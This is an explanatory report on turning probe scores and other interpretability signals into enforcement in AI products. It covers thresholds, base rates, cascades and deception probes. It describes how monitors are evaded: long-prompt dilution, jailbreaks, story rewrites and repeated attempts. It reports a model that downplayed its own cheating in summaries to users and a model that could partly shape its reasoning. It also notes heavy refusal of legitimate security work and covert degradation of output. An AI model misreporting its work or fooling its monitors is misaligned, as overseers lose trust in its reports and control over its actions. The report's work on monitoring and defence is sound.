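# Using interpretability signals to enforce policy in AI systems: risks and requirements

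## Internal signals and the difference between monitoring and enforcement

Companies that run large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, set policies on what the models may help with. They enforce these policies by training the model to refuse, placing instructions in front of each conversation and running separate programs over the text going in and out. Malicious requests still get through these layers, as Zhang, Ruan and colleagues point out in *Language Model Security Modules* (2026).

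Interpretability research studies the computation inside a model and offers another source of evidence. Its tools produce scores that track harmful intent or content while the model is still producing its answer, and some providers already use such scores in their products. A company can store the scores for its staff to study. It can also connect them to the software that serves the model, so that a high score stops an answer automatically. A wrong score does little damage in a log but directly affects a user when it stops an answer.

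### What the signals are

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which the model uses to choose the next token.

A probe is a small classifier that reads activations and returns a score for some property, such as harmful intent. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

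score = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the activation, w the list of weights and b the constant. Suppose a security engineer asks a model for a working exploit, meaning code that breaks in through a software flaw, to use on a server that her employer owns and has asked her to test. A real activation has thousands of numbers, but suppose this one has three, (0.8, −1.2, 2.0). The probe's weights are (1.0, 0.5, 1.5) and its constant is −2. The weighted sum is 0.8 − 0.6 + 3.0 = 3.2. Adding the constant gives 1.2, and applying the function σ gives a score of about 0.77. If the activation's third number were 0.4 instead of 2.0, the score would be about 0.23.

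Developers run the model on prompts they have labelled harmful or harmless and adjust the probe's weights until its scores match the labels. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, trained probes at Anthropic on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which tried to elicit information about building biological weapons. A prompt has many tokens, so they also needed a way to turn many activations into one score. A plain average did badly on long prompts because the rest of the text outweighed a short dangerous passage. They instead scored every token, kept a running average in which the newest token counts for half, and took the highest value that average reached.

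So the engineer's score of 0.77 measures how closely the model's internal representation of her request resembles its representations of requests that someone labelled harmful. It doesn't mean there is a 77% chance that she is a criminal.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a combination of features instead of scoring it directly. It has a very large set of features, but only a few are active at once, and many respond to a single recognisable concept. A developer can then write a rule that compares a named feature's value with a threshold. One policy that Zhang and colleagues built on a transcoder, a closely related tool, uses 15 of its 163,840 features. The advantage of such rules is that a person can see which concept triggered them. The case for their accuracy is weaker. *GateWatch* (2026), a paper on low-compute monitoring, cites evidence that probes built on such features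 do not consistently outperform ordinary probes, although the features require extra computation.

Researchers can also modify activations. A steering vector is a direction that a developer adds to the activations to change the model's behavior, for instance to push it towards a safe answer. It is an intervention rather than a signal, but a signal can trigger it.

### Classifiers that read text, and reasoning that a model writes

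Most moderation tools are separate models that read the prompt, the answer or both, and don't use activations. Such a classifier has its own knowledge, and a company can keep it when replacing the model it guards. But running it takes extra computation. Cunningham and colleagues put the overhead at about 25% when Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, screens the traffic of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They assumed roughly 0.1% for a probe, because the guarded model has already done nearly all the computation. The probe figure is illustrative, since the real one depends on confidential details.

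A probe takes little compute to run, but it depends on the model's internals. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) describes activation monitors as tied to the internal geometry of one version of a model. A probe also can't detect a behaviour unless the model represents that behaviour in its activations.

Companies often refer to a "classifier" without specifying its input. Anthropic, for example, describes the biology classifiers on its model Claude Fable 5 as smaller, automated AI systems, which does not establish that they use internal signals. By contrast, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a linear probe on activations that screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger stage. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports "activation classifiers" on two of the three GPT-5.6 models, trained separately for each because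 activation patterns differ between models.

Chain-of-thought monitoring is closer to internal signals. It reads the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and can catch things that never appear in the answer. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested this on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models. According to OpenAI's summary of the results, monitors that saw only the model's actions were much less reliable than monitors that read its reasoning. In one set of tasks, the model often described its own strategy as cheating in its reasoning, then played this down or left it out in its summary for the user.

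But a chain of thought is still text that the model produces. The institute found that GPT-5.6 Sol had some ability to control what its reasoning contained, though it saw no evidence that this yet invalidates the method. *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports that written reasoning from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, became harder to monitor under some adversarial conditions. A probe does not need the model to write anything down. However, a person can read a chain of thought and dispute its reasoning, which is not possible with a probe score such as 0.77.

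### Monitors and controllers

A monitor is a signal whose output goes into a record or to a person and does not itself change what the system does. A controller is a signal whose output automatically changes what the system does. The same probe with the same weights can be either.

Monitoring and enforcement correspond fairly well to oversight and control, which Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* because laws and standards use the two terms interchangeably. In their account, control happens before or during operation, is part of running the system and aims to prevent failures, as when a probe triggers a refusal. Oversight either happens afterwards or is a matter of policy and governance, and it works through detection, repair and incentives to improve, as in a weekly review of probe scores.

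An alert that reaches a person in time to intervene is hard to classify. Manheim and Homewood call this preventative oversight and add that it ultimately requires control, because an alert prevents nothing unless somebody can stop what it warns about. The signal here is still a monitor, since the person makes the change.

Their analysis also shows that turning a monitor into a controller requires either a human judging in real time or a prior definition of what is allowed. A developer using a monitor can leave the hard judgement until somebody has seen the case, but a controller requires the developer to make it before the engineer types anything, for every request that will ever produce the same score.

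An internal signal can also have limited authority. In OpenAI's design for GPT-5.6, a suspicious activation pattern pauses the text streaming to the user. A separate check then determines whether the content is harmful, and the system either blocks the rest or resumes. The activation classifier is a controller because it triggers the pause without a person, but it can't block the text itself.

### Why developers want a signal to act

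Speed is one reason. A model delivers an exploit in seconds or minutes, so a reviewer who opens the case the next morning is too late to stop it. Manheim and Homewood note more generally that some systems, such as a car's fuel injection, run too fast for a human supervisor to intervene before the harm occurs.

Nobody can hire enough people to read every conversation, and even automated reading is expensive. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking everything with a comparably capable model could double the cost of the service. Anthropic, by contrast, puts the added computation of its probe-based system at roughly 1%.

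The strongest reason to block outputs rather than only monitor them is that some harms cannot be reversed. A bank that discovers fraud in time can reverse the transaction, so detection after the fact works reasonably well. An AI company cannot take back an exploit that a user has already copied. Anthropic defends its broad blocking of biology requests by arguing that misuse in that field could be catastrophic.

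These reasons must be weighed against the harm to legitimate users. *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, 2026) reports that many cyber defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models. The three reasons support acting before the answer reaches the user, which a pause does, but they do not show that a score should immediately close someone's account.

### One request, from log entry to training reward

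A signal can have seven kinds of consequence, listed roughly from weakest to strongest: a log entry, human review, a held or refused answer, fallback to a weaker model, a change to the model's computation, suspension of an account, and use as a reward in training. The security engineer's request, which scored 0.77, could lead to any of them.

The engineer's case is deliberately hard. Anthropic classifies exploit development as "high-risk dual use", meaning work that security professionals do every day but that is dangerous in other hands. The difference depends on who is doing the work and under what authorization. The engineer has her employer's written permission, but if she pasted it into the conversation, a probe couldn't check the signature.

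If the signal only triggers a log entry, she gets her exploit and notices nothing. Software makes the entry by a fixed rule, and nobody has yet decided anything about her. Staff can correct or delete the entry later. But if she were an attacker, she would already have the exploit, and nobody could take it back. At every level of response, milder consequences for the user can do less about a harm already under way.

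Human review gives the decision to a person, who can ask about the permission. A mistaken decision is easy to reverse before anyone acts on it. However, the reviewer may not really make the decision. Manheim and Homewood warn of systems in which a human approves a predetermined outcome, which makes an automated process appear to have human oversight.

At the next step, the signal controls what the system does. The system either holds the engineer's answer while a further check runs, so she sees a delay, or refuses and shows her a fixed message. Software makes both decisions. A hold can be lifted automatically within moments. A refusal stands for that request, although she can rephrase it or seek a different status. For example, Anthropic offers vetted security professionals access with fewer blocking classifiers.

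Fallback also happens automatically and sends the request to a less capable model. Many users would rather have a weaker answer than none, so it is debatable whether fallback should rank above refusal. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists exploit generation among the requests that may go to the older Opus 4.8, but does not state whether the classifiers read text or activations. The engineer would see a notice and could switch back, but the same safeguard may trigger again while her original request remains in the conversation.

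A changed computation is harder to notice. If the signal switches on a steering vector, for example, the same model continues with altered activations. An operator can rerun the request without the change, but only if somebody knows to ask. An engineer who receives an exploit that looks competent but fails may conclude that the server is safe. Anthropic's Fable 5 at first limited its effectiveness on certain AI development requests without telling the user. After an outcry, the company apologised and made the safeguard visible, as the software developer Simon Willison recorded on his weblog. His account does not link that safeguard to an internal signal, but the objection to hidden degradation applies whatever triggers it.

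Suspension applies to the person rather than to a single request. It usually follows a pattern of flags rather than one score, and either software or staff may decide. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a documentation page for developers who build on its models, describes one version, in which unspecified "signals" of suspicious activity trigger the suspension. If the engineer's company has given each user a separate identifier, OpenAI may suspend her alone, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, the whole organisation may temporarily lose access. The company can appeal before the seven-day period ends, but even if access is restored, the engineer has lost the days she was suspended, and the unpatched server has been online during that time.

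The last consequence affects people who never made the request. Developers can use a probe's score as a reward in training, so the model learns to produce answers with low scores. They decide this in advance, and an automatic process applies the decision across many examples. If requests like the engineer's are among them, the next version of the model may be less willing to help any defender with an exploit. A support desk can't reverse that for her, because the developer would have to return to an earlier version of the model or retrain it.

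## How a score becomes a decision: thresholds, rare events and the cost of errors

The security engineer's request scored 0.77. Whether she gets her exploit depends on another number, the threshold, which somebody at the company chose before she typed anything. Kramár and colleagues, who built probes against cyber misuse for Google's Gemini models, use the usual rule:

flag the input if σ(f(X) + b) > τ

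Here X is the activations of all the input's tokens, f is the probe's calculation, b is its constant and τ is the threshold. Her request triggers whatever consequence the company has attached to a flag if τ is 0.5, but not if τ is 0.9. Changing τ doesn't change the probe. Lowering τ catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones.

### One score for a million tokens

The rule needs one score for the whole input, and the standard linear probe gets it by averaging over the tokens:

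f(X) = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

where xⱼ is the activation at token j, w is the list of weights and n is the number of tokens. An invented example shows how badly this dilutes a short harmful passage. Suppose the passage has 20 tokens that each contribute +4, every other token contributes −1, and b is zero. In a prompt of 40 tokens the average is (80 − 20)/40 = 1.5, which σ turns into a score of 0.82. Paste the same passage into 980 tokens of ordinary code and the average drops to (80 − 980)/1,000 = −0.9, a score of 0.29. The model can still read the passage and act on it.

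An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but the ordinary tokens in a long prompt can still outweigh the dangerous ones. If a prompt contains 20 dangerous tokens and each counts for 150 ordinary ones, together they count for 3,000. That is enough to outweigh the rest of a 1,000-token prompt, but Gemini accepts about a million tokens, and in a prompt of that length they would carry only about 0.3% of the weight.

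MultiMax, a design that Kramár and colleagues introduced, replaces the average with a maximum:

f(X) = maxⱼ(v₁·yⱼ) + maxⱼ(v₂·yⱼ) + … + maxⱼ(v_H·yⱼ)

A small neural network first turns each activation xⱼ into yⱼ. Each of the H "heads" then scores the tokens with its own learned weights v and uses only the highest-scoring one. In the example above, the maximum is 4 for both prompts, so ordinary text no longer lowers the score.

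Harmless text can still raise the maximum score, because each additional token is another chance to score high and one high-scoring token is enough. One MultiMax probe flagged 7.76% of very long harmless prompts, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82.14%. For most of its experiments, the team chose a compromise that takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and then uses the highest of those averages. This reduces the effect of a single stray token and prevents distant text from diluting a harmful passage.

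Averaging across tokens can work well. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) looked for conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. Probes that combined all the tokens did best, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. Even so, the team could lower its probe's score by putting a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary before a request for instructions on harassing people in the streets.

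### What the Gemini study tested and found

Kramár and colleagues studied cyber-offensive prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a hard domain because attack requests look much like defenders' questions and somewhat like everyday coding. They trained their probes on 3,175 examples. Only 41 were multi-turn attacks, and none were long inputs, because training on long inputs cost 22 times as much.

Every test set differed from the training data in some way. The ordinary prompts came from a different Google product. The team made the long prompts by surrounding a request with whole code repositories, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The multi-turn attacks began innocently and escalated. The team also applied published jailbreaks, which are wording tricks that get a request past a model's safeguards, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite attacks as stories.

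The researchers chose each threshold by minimising a weighted error on separate validation data. The weights were 50 for the false positive rate on ordinary traffic, 5 for the miss rate on attacks and 2 for the false positive rate on harmless security questions. The researchers reasoned that attacks are very rare and that ordinary users should almost never trigger the probe. They considered an occasional wrong flag on a security question acceptable, though the engineer asking it might disagree.

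The table gives the results for three probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which the team prompted to classify the same inputs.

| Test set | Linear probe (average) | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless inputs flagged** | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short security questions | 11.41% | 10.07% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
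| Very long coding prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Multi-turn security conversations | 8.20% | 3.28% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.69% | 9.98% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Very long attacks | 99.13% | 87.88% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Multi-turn attacks | 63.32% | 35.91% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Published jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.40% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.56% | 43.39% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

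The averaging probe missed nearly every long attack, as expected, since averaging dilutes the signal across a long input. The selected probe missed 3.03% of them, though it had not trained on any long inputs. This improvement came from changing how the probe combines tokens rather than from collecting more data.

The selected probe still performed poorly on other shifts, missing about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks and more than 40% of the attacks rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on both but still missed a fifth of those rewritten as stories. The researchers conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

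The running average that Cunningham and colleagues used at Anthropic also had mixed results here. It missed only 1.73% of the long attacks but flagged 13.55% of long harmless prompts and 75.41% of harmless multi-turn security conversations. A method that works on one company's data should therefore be tested again on another's, even when both teams are trying to solve the same dilution problem.

The study covers one kind of misuse and tests probes only on inputs, so it doesn't show whether a probe could catch an answer that turns harmful halfway through. Many of its error bars are also wide.

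### Sending the uncertain cases to a language model

A single threshold treats a score just above it like a score far above it. A cascade uses two thresholds instead, and a language model judges whatever falls between them:

- if f(X) ≤ τ₁, allow the input
- if τ₁ < f(X) < τ₂, ask the language model
- if f(X) ≥ τ₂, flag the input

Kramár and colleagues used their selected probe to screen prompts before Gemini 2.5 Flash, which then processed fewer than one in ten. The combination cost roughly a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt, and it had a lower weighted error than either component alone. The saving is clear, but the error ranking is tentative because the error bars overlap.

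A cascade can beat the language model alone, even though the language model is the more capable judge, because the probe was right about some clear cases that Flash got wrong. Past a certain point, sending Flash more prompts increased the error. McKenzie and colleagues found something similar with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Adding a language model weaker than their probe still improved the result, which suggests that the two make different mistakes.

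Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ is also a cascade. In such a system, the probe decides alone when an input scores above τ₂, so the choice of τ₂ determines how much authority the probe has. A company that doesn't want the probe to decide alone can set τ₂ so high that no input scores above it, and the language model then has to confirm every flag. OpenAI's pause-and-check design for GPT-5.6 divides authority in much the same way.

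### When almost every exchange is harmless

Error rates like those in the table describe harmful and harmless inputs separately. Performance in a real service also depends on how common each kind of input is, and harmful requests are rare.

A hypothetical service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. Its detector catches 95% of the harmful ones and has a false positive rate of 0.05%, lower than the selected Gemini probe's rate on any test set of harmless inputs.

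- Harmful exchanges flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- Harmless exchanges flagged: 9,999,900 × 0.0005 ≈ 5,000
- Share of flags that are right: 95 / 5,095 ≈ 1.9%

So if a detector flags one in 2,000 harmless exchanges, more than 98% of its flags are false positives. For half of the flags to be correct, the company would have to lower the false positive rate to about one in 105,000.

For a review queue, this is an excellent result. Before the detector ran, a reviewer would have had to read about 100,000 exchanges to find a harmful one. Now it takes about 54. At five minutes each, the whole queue takes roughly 425 hours, which is expensive but possible, and the harmless users never learn that anyone looked. (Some would object to that too, but it isn't the same complaint as a refusal.)

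With automatic refusal, the same detector stops 95 harmful exchanges but also turns away 5,000 people who did nothing wrong, and no one reviews the cases first. Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful the 95 exchanges would have been, which the detector's accuracy doesn't measure.

The selected Gemini probe would produce a much longer queue. At its false-positive rate of 0.7% on ordinary short prompts, it would flag about 70,000 harmless exchanges and 91 harmful ones, so about one flag in 770 would be correct. This is one reason to run a second check on the exchanges it flags.

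How much a second check helps depends on what the 5,000 wrongly flagged exchanges contain. Suppose Gemini 2.5 Flash reviews every flag in the illustrative service before the service acts, with the same error rates as in the study. It would keep about 87 of the 95 harmful exchanges. If the wrongly flagged exchanges are a random sample of ordinary traffic, Flash would wrongly confirm about 15 of them, and 85% of the remaining flags would be right. But a cyber probe's false alarms probably aren't a random sample. If they are mostly security questions like the engineer's, Flash would wrongly confirm 14.09% of them, or about 700, and only 11% of the remaining flags would be right. A company that measures each stage separately and multiplies the error rates together will therefore underestimate how many wrong flags remain.

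A false positive rate this low is also hard to verify. If a detector flags none of n harmless examples, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% therefore takes about 6,000 harmless examples without a single flag. In the Gemini study, the attention probe flagged none of the 812 long harmless prompts, but its true rate could still be 0.37%, which would mean 37,000 wrong flags in 10 million long exchanges.

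The share of harmful traffic can also change. If an attack campaign raised the number of harmful exchanges from 100 to 1,000, about 16% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

### Many checks in one session

So far each exchange has had one check. An AI agent, meaning a model that works through a task in many steps and uses tools along the way, may go through hundreds. If every check has a false positive rate of 0.05% and the session stops at the first flag, the chance that a harmless session of 200 checks gets stopped is

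1 − (1 − 0.0005)²⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

This assumes that the checks are independent, and in practice they won't be. A session about penetration testing that looks suspicious at step 10 will probably look suspicious at step 11 too. When false alarms cluster this way, the system stops fewer sessions overall, but it stops the same people repeatedly. It could stop most of a security engineer's sessions and never flag a web designer's.

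The total false positive rate can't exceed the number of checks times the rate for each, however the checks are related. Here that limit is 200 × 0.05% = 10%. A company that will tolerate stopping 1% of harmless sessions can therefore allow each of 200 checks a false positive rate of 0.005%. Setting rates this way is cautious, but it catches fewer violations because such a low rate requires a very high threshold.

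Repetition also helps attackers. Kramár and colleagues found that an attacker model did better when it started afresh on each attempt than when it learned from its earlier failures. With an optimised prompt, 26% of single attempts got past the monitor and produced a harmful answer. If every request were equally easy to disguise and the attempts were independent, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 95% of the time. The real figure is lower because some requests are harder to disguise than others, but the miss rate for one attempt still understates how often a persistent attacker will succeed. Kramár and colleagues also advise against choosing at random between thresholds, since an attacker could resubmit a request until it met a lenient one.

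### A false-alarm budget for a whole run

Splitting a budget evenly across steps is wasteful because it doesn't distinguish one odd step from a steady pattern. Chen, Chen and colleagues (*Learn then Bet*, 2026) set a budget for the entire run and let evidence accumulate. They wanted to stop coding agents that were going to fail anyway, and their monitor uses visible events such as tool errors and repeated actions rather than activations. But the mathematics requires only a yes or no at each step, which a probe with a threshold also supplies.

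The evidence E starts at 1. At each step t, the method updates it:

Eₜ = Eₜ₋₁ × exp(λ·Xₜ) / (1 − p₀ + p₀·exp(λ))

Xₜ is 1 if the monitor fires at that step and 0 if it doesn't. The number p₀ is how often the monitor may fire in a run that should be left alone, and λ controls how strongly each step counts. The system intervenes when the evidence E reaches 1/α, which is 100 when α = 0.01.

One can think of E as the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and keeps betting that the monitor fires more often than p₀. The denominator makes the bet fair, so if the monitor fires with probability p₀, her money stays the same on average. If the game is fair and she can't borrow, her chance of turning 1 into 100 is at most 1 in 100, no matter how long she plays. This is why α limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole run instead of at each step.

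The monitor will still fire more often than p₀ on some good runs, meaning runs that should continue. The method allows this for a share ε₀ of good runs, so the chance of wrongly stopping a good run is at most α + ε₀. Chen and colleagues used α = 0.01 and ε₀ = 0.1, which would give a limit of 11%. Because they also learned the monitor's rules from data, their full guarantee adds terms for the errors that learning can introduce.

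The guarantee depends on two assumptions. The first is exchangeability, which means that future good runs must not differ systematically from past good runs, and likewise for bad runs. The second is stability, which roughly means that leaving one run out of the training data must not change the learned monitor's behaviour much. For misuse detection, exchangeability is harder to believe, because attackers change their methods once a defence starts to work. This undermines the guarantee for detection. The guarantee for false alarms is somewhat safer because it concerns harmless runs, but a new product or a new kind of customer could break it.

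Chen and colleagues tested the method on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, with the small model Ministral 3 8B. They learned the rules from 180 runs and evaluated them on the other 120. The monitor stopped 29 of the 98 failing runs and saved 34.46% of the tokens. It also stopped 3 of the 22 runs that would have succeeded (13.64%). This is above the 11% bound, but with only 22 such runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 35%, so the result neither confirms nor refutes the bound.

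For misuse, the larger difficulty is how slowly the evidence builds up. With the settings from the experiment, where p₀ was 0.78 and λ about 0.33, each firing multiplies the evidence by about 1.07 and each quiet step by about 0.77. Even if the monitor fires at every step, the evidence takes 73 steps to reach 100. That delay is tolerable when it only wastes some computation, but an agent could hand over a working exploit long before then. A lower p₀ would make each firing count for more, but only if harmless runs rarely set the monitor off, which may not be true for security work.

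### Setting the threshold from the costs

How likely must it be that an exchange is harmful before a company should act? Let p be that probability, given the score. Let B be the harm that the action prevents when the exchange is harmful, and C the cost of the action when it is harmless. Acting is worthwhile when

p·B > (1 − p)·C, or equivalently p > C / (B + C)

Both B and C depend on the action. Logging an exchange and refusing it have different costs and prevent different amounts of harm, so they generally need different thresholds even with the same probe.

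An example with invented numbers shows how far apart the thresholds for review and refusal can be. The unit is the cost of one human review, so reviewing a harmless exchange costs 1. Reviewing a harmful exchange afterwards is too late to stop the exploit, but staff can close the account and prevent later attacks, which is worth 2,000. Refusing a harmful request prevents the exploit itself, which is worth 10,000. Refusing a harmless request stops a legitimate user's work and may lose the company a customer, for a loss of 200. Review is then worthwhile when p, the probability of harm, is above 1/2,001, or about 0.05%. Refusal is worthwhile only when p is above 200/10,200, or about 2%.

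Of the 5,095 flags in the earlier example, 1.9% were right. Reviewing them all costs 5,000 on harmless exchanges and gains 190,000. Refusing them all prevents 950,000 of harm but costs harmless users 1,000,000, a net loss of 50,000. If the probe is any good, the flags with the highest scores are right more often than the 1.9% average. The company can therefore set a higher threshold for refusal and review the flags that fall below it.

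To turn p into a threshold on the score, the company needs to know how much more common a given score is among harmful exchanges than among harmless ones. Call this ratio L, and let π be the share of all exchanges that are harmful. Then

p / (1 − p) = L × π / (1 − π)

With one harmful exchange in 100,000, the invented costs require L to be above 50 for review and above 2,000 for refusal. Suppose half of the probe's training examples were harmful, and that on that mixture a score of 0.77 meant a 77% chance of harm. Then L would be 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3. In real traffic, the chance that the engineer's request is harmful would be about 1 in 30,000, too low even for review. This assumption is generous, because probe scores are often not accurate probabilities even on familiar data. McKenzie and colleagues had to work around this problem when choosing which cases to pass to a language model.

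One can also run the calculation backwards, from a chosen weighting to the relative harm it assigns to each error. On their validation data, Kramár and colleagues gave the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the missed attack rate. If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, this weighting treats a single missed attack as 10,000 times as bad as a single wrong flag, because harmless exchanges vastly outnumber attacks. That is reasonable when a flag only sends the prompt to a further check, but much harder to defend when the probe refuses by itself, unless the potential harm is very large.

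The team had earlier given missed attacks a weight of 1, but raised it to 5 because the miss rates were so high. With the higher weight, the selected design missed 8.58% of short attacks, down from 16.71%, and 42.46% of attacks rewritten as stories, down from 69.61%. It also flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, up from 0.21%. Which weight is better depends on the consequences of each kind of error.

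McKenzie and colleagues draw the same distinction from their results. At a false positive rate of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. They judge that neither could work alone where a false positive directly affects a user, but they accept false positive rates as high as 20% to 40% for a first filter whose flags only trigger further analysis.

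Severe potential harm can lower the threshold for refusal again. If a missed request could do 1,000,000 of the invented units of harm, refusal is the better choice at a probability of just 0.02%, and a company would knowingly refuse thousands of harmless requests for each harmful one. Anthropic accepts this kind of trade when it deliberately blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless.

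A short pause delays a harmless user by a few seconds, so C is close to the cost of a log entry. If the check that follows is good, the pause can prevent nearly as much harm as a refusal, so its threshold can be very low. Suspending an account needs a much higher threshold. If a wrongful suspension has a cost of 20,000 and a rightful one prevents harm worth 10,000, the company should be two-thirds sure before it acts. No score from a single request in this section gives it close to that much certainty.

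## What a signal measures, and whether acting on it has the intended effect

The calculations so far cover how often a probe is right, but not what it responds to. Suppose a company trains a probe on requests labelled "harmful intent", and the security engineer's request gets a high score. The probe may be responding to her intent, to the topic of exploits, or just to the word "exploit". If nearly all the harmful requests in the test set contain that word and nearly all the harmless ones don't, the company can't tell which from the probe's accuracy.

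### Three claims behind one score

Someone who says that a signal "works" may be making any of three claims:

- prediction: the score tends to be higher when the behaviour occurs
- representation: the score tracks the property that its label names, rather than something that usually comes with it
- causation: changing the activations behind the score changes the behaviour

An old barometer measures air pressure, though its dial is labeled "rain" and "fair". It predicts rain reasonably well, but pushing the needle to "fair" won't prevent rain.

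Logging needs only prediction, and rough prediction is enough if a person reviews the case before anyone acts on it. Blocking needs prediction that holds on live traffic, including requests reworded to get past the probe. It doesn't need causation, because the software can withhold an answer whether or not the activations the probe reads caused it. It depends indirectly on representation, because a probe that relies on the word "exploit" stops working once attackers avoid the word. Steering needs causation, and the change must also leave the model's other behaviour intact.

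Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, similarly match evidence to its use. They consider evidence of what a model does in a stated setting enough to justify monitoring. Evidence of harmful downstream effects, in their view, strengthens the case for restricting deployment. They ask for causal evidence only when a safety argument must hold under changed conditions. They call the scheme indicative because the right standard also depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

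Anyone who claims that a signal is predictive has to say what it predicts. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small open models arithmetic problems of two to four steps and planted a wrong result in an earlier step. Their probe distinguished corrupted from clean problems with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model variants. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. But among the corrupted problems, the probe was close to chance at predicting which ones would end in a wrong answer. A controller that stopped every flagged run would therefore also stop runs in which the model would have reached the right answer.

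### Whether a probe reads more than the words

A model computes its activations from text, so a probe may only be picking up evidence that a simple word counter could find. Researchers can test this by writing inputs whose wording suggests the wrong answer, then comparing the probe with classifiers that use only the text.

*Structured but Silent* (2026) reports such a test for probes that classify what capabilities a request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading cues, probes on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, classified the targeted property correctly 79.09% of the time. Two text classifiers, one based on short word sequences and one on a numerical summary of each sentence, were correct about 62% of the time. The activations therefore carry information that these classifiers miss. However, the probes were still wrong on about one in five of these requests, and the result doesn't show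 that they would outperform a capable language model reading the same text.

Deception probes do worse on this kind of test. Gupta and colleagues ran two existing probes on honest text that looks deceptive: sarcasm, a game in which only wrong answers count, a medieval peasant's beliefs, and translations or recitals of a deceptive line. The probes often flagged this text as deceptive. They seem to respond to falsehood or dramatic framing rather than an intention to mislead. A court interpreter who asks a model to translate a fraudster's letter could trigger the same mistake.

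*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 deception probes and finds that the design of the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation, explains 70.6% of the variation in their performance. The choice of training data or layer explains far less. Selecting the best single probe raised the AUROC by 0.032, while matching probes to types of deception after the fact raised it by 0.108. The word "deception" evidently covers several properties, so a company does better to decide which ones it is worried about.

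The labels may also be wrong. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, looked for lies by asking a model a question neutrally, asking again under pressure, and comparing the answers. When they had GPT-5 recheck the labels with full information about each case, about a quarter of them changed. Some models had probably given a different answer by chance. A detector trained on the original labels could score well on a test set labeled the same way by learning to spot changed answers, whether or not the model had lied.

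### Lie detectors on unfamiliar lies

A detector may have learned to recognize a property in general or only in one group of examples. The usual way to find out is to test it on examples of a different kind. The Liars' Bench benchmark (Kretschmar et al., 2025) tested detectors this way on models that researchers had prompted or trained to lie. According to *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), both families of detectors that Liars' Bench tested, including activation probes, performed near chance in many settings.

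Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute questioned such results. Lying means saying something while believing it is false, and a model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it. The researchers examined seven families of models built for this kind of research and found limited evidence that most held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. If a model doesn't hold the relevant belief, a detector that finds no lie may be correct.

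The researchers trained 13 models and used the models' written reasoning to check the hidden belief. One type of model assumes that the user is female. It uses feminine endings when asked to translate a diary entry into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly. The researchers also collected lies that 31 open models told when prompted to.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. On prompted lies, an existing probe design had a median of 0.85 and the team's new design had 0.81. On the trained models, these medians fell to 0.52 and 0.65. The team trained a new probe for every model, so the drop can't be due to outdated probes. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, but the team had selected the test cases by reading that reasoning, which favours this method.

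The existing probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. It still tended to rank lies above honest answers, but the threshold the team had set on ordinary instructions was in the wrong place. Someone reading a ranked list could still use such a probe, but a controller that acts at the fixed threshold would do little better than chance.

Hopkins and colleagues saw a similar drop when the detectors were fine-tuned language models rather than probes. The AUROC was 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data and about 0.70 to 0.75 on new types. Superficial similarity between two settings predicted transfer better than the category of lie did.

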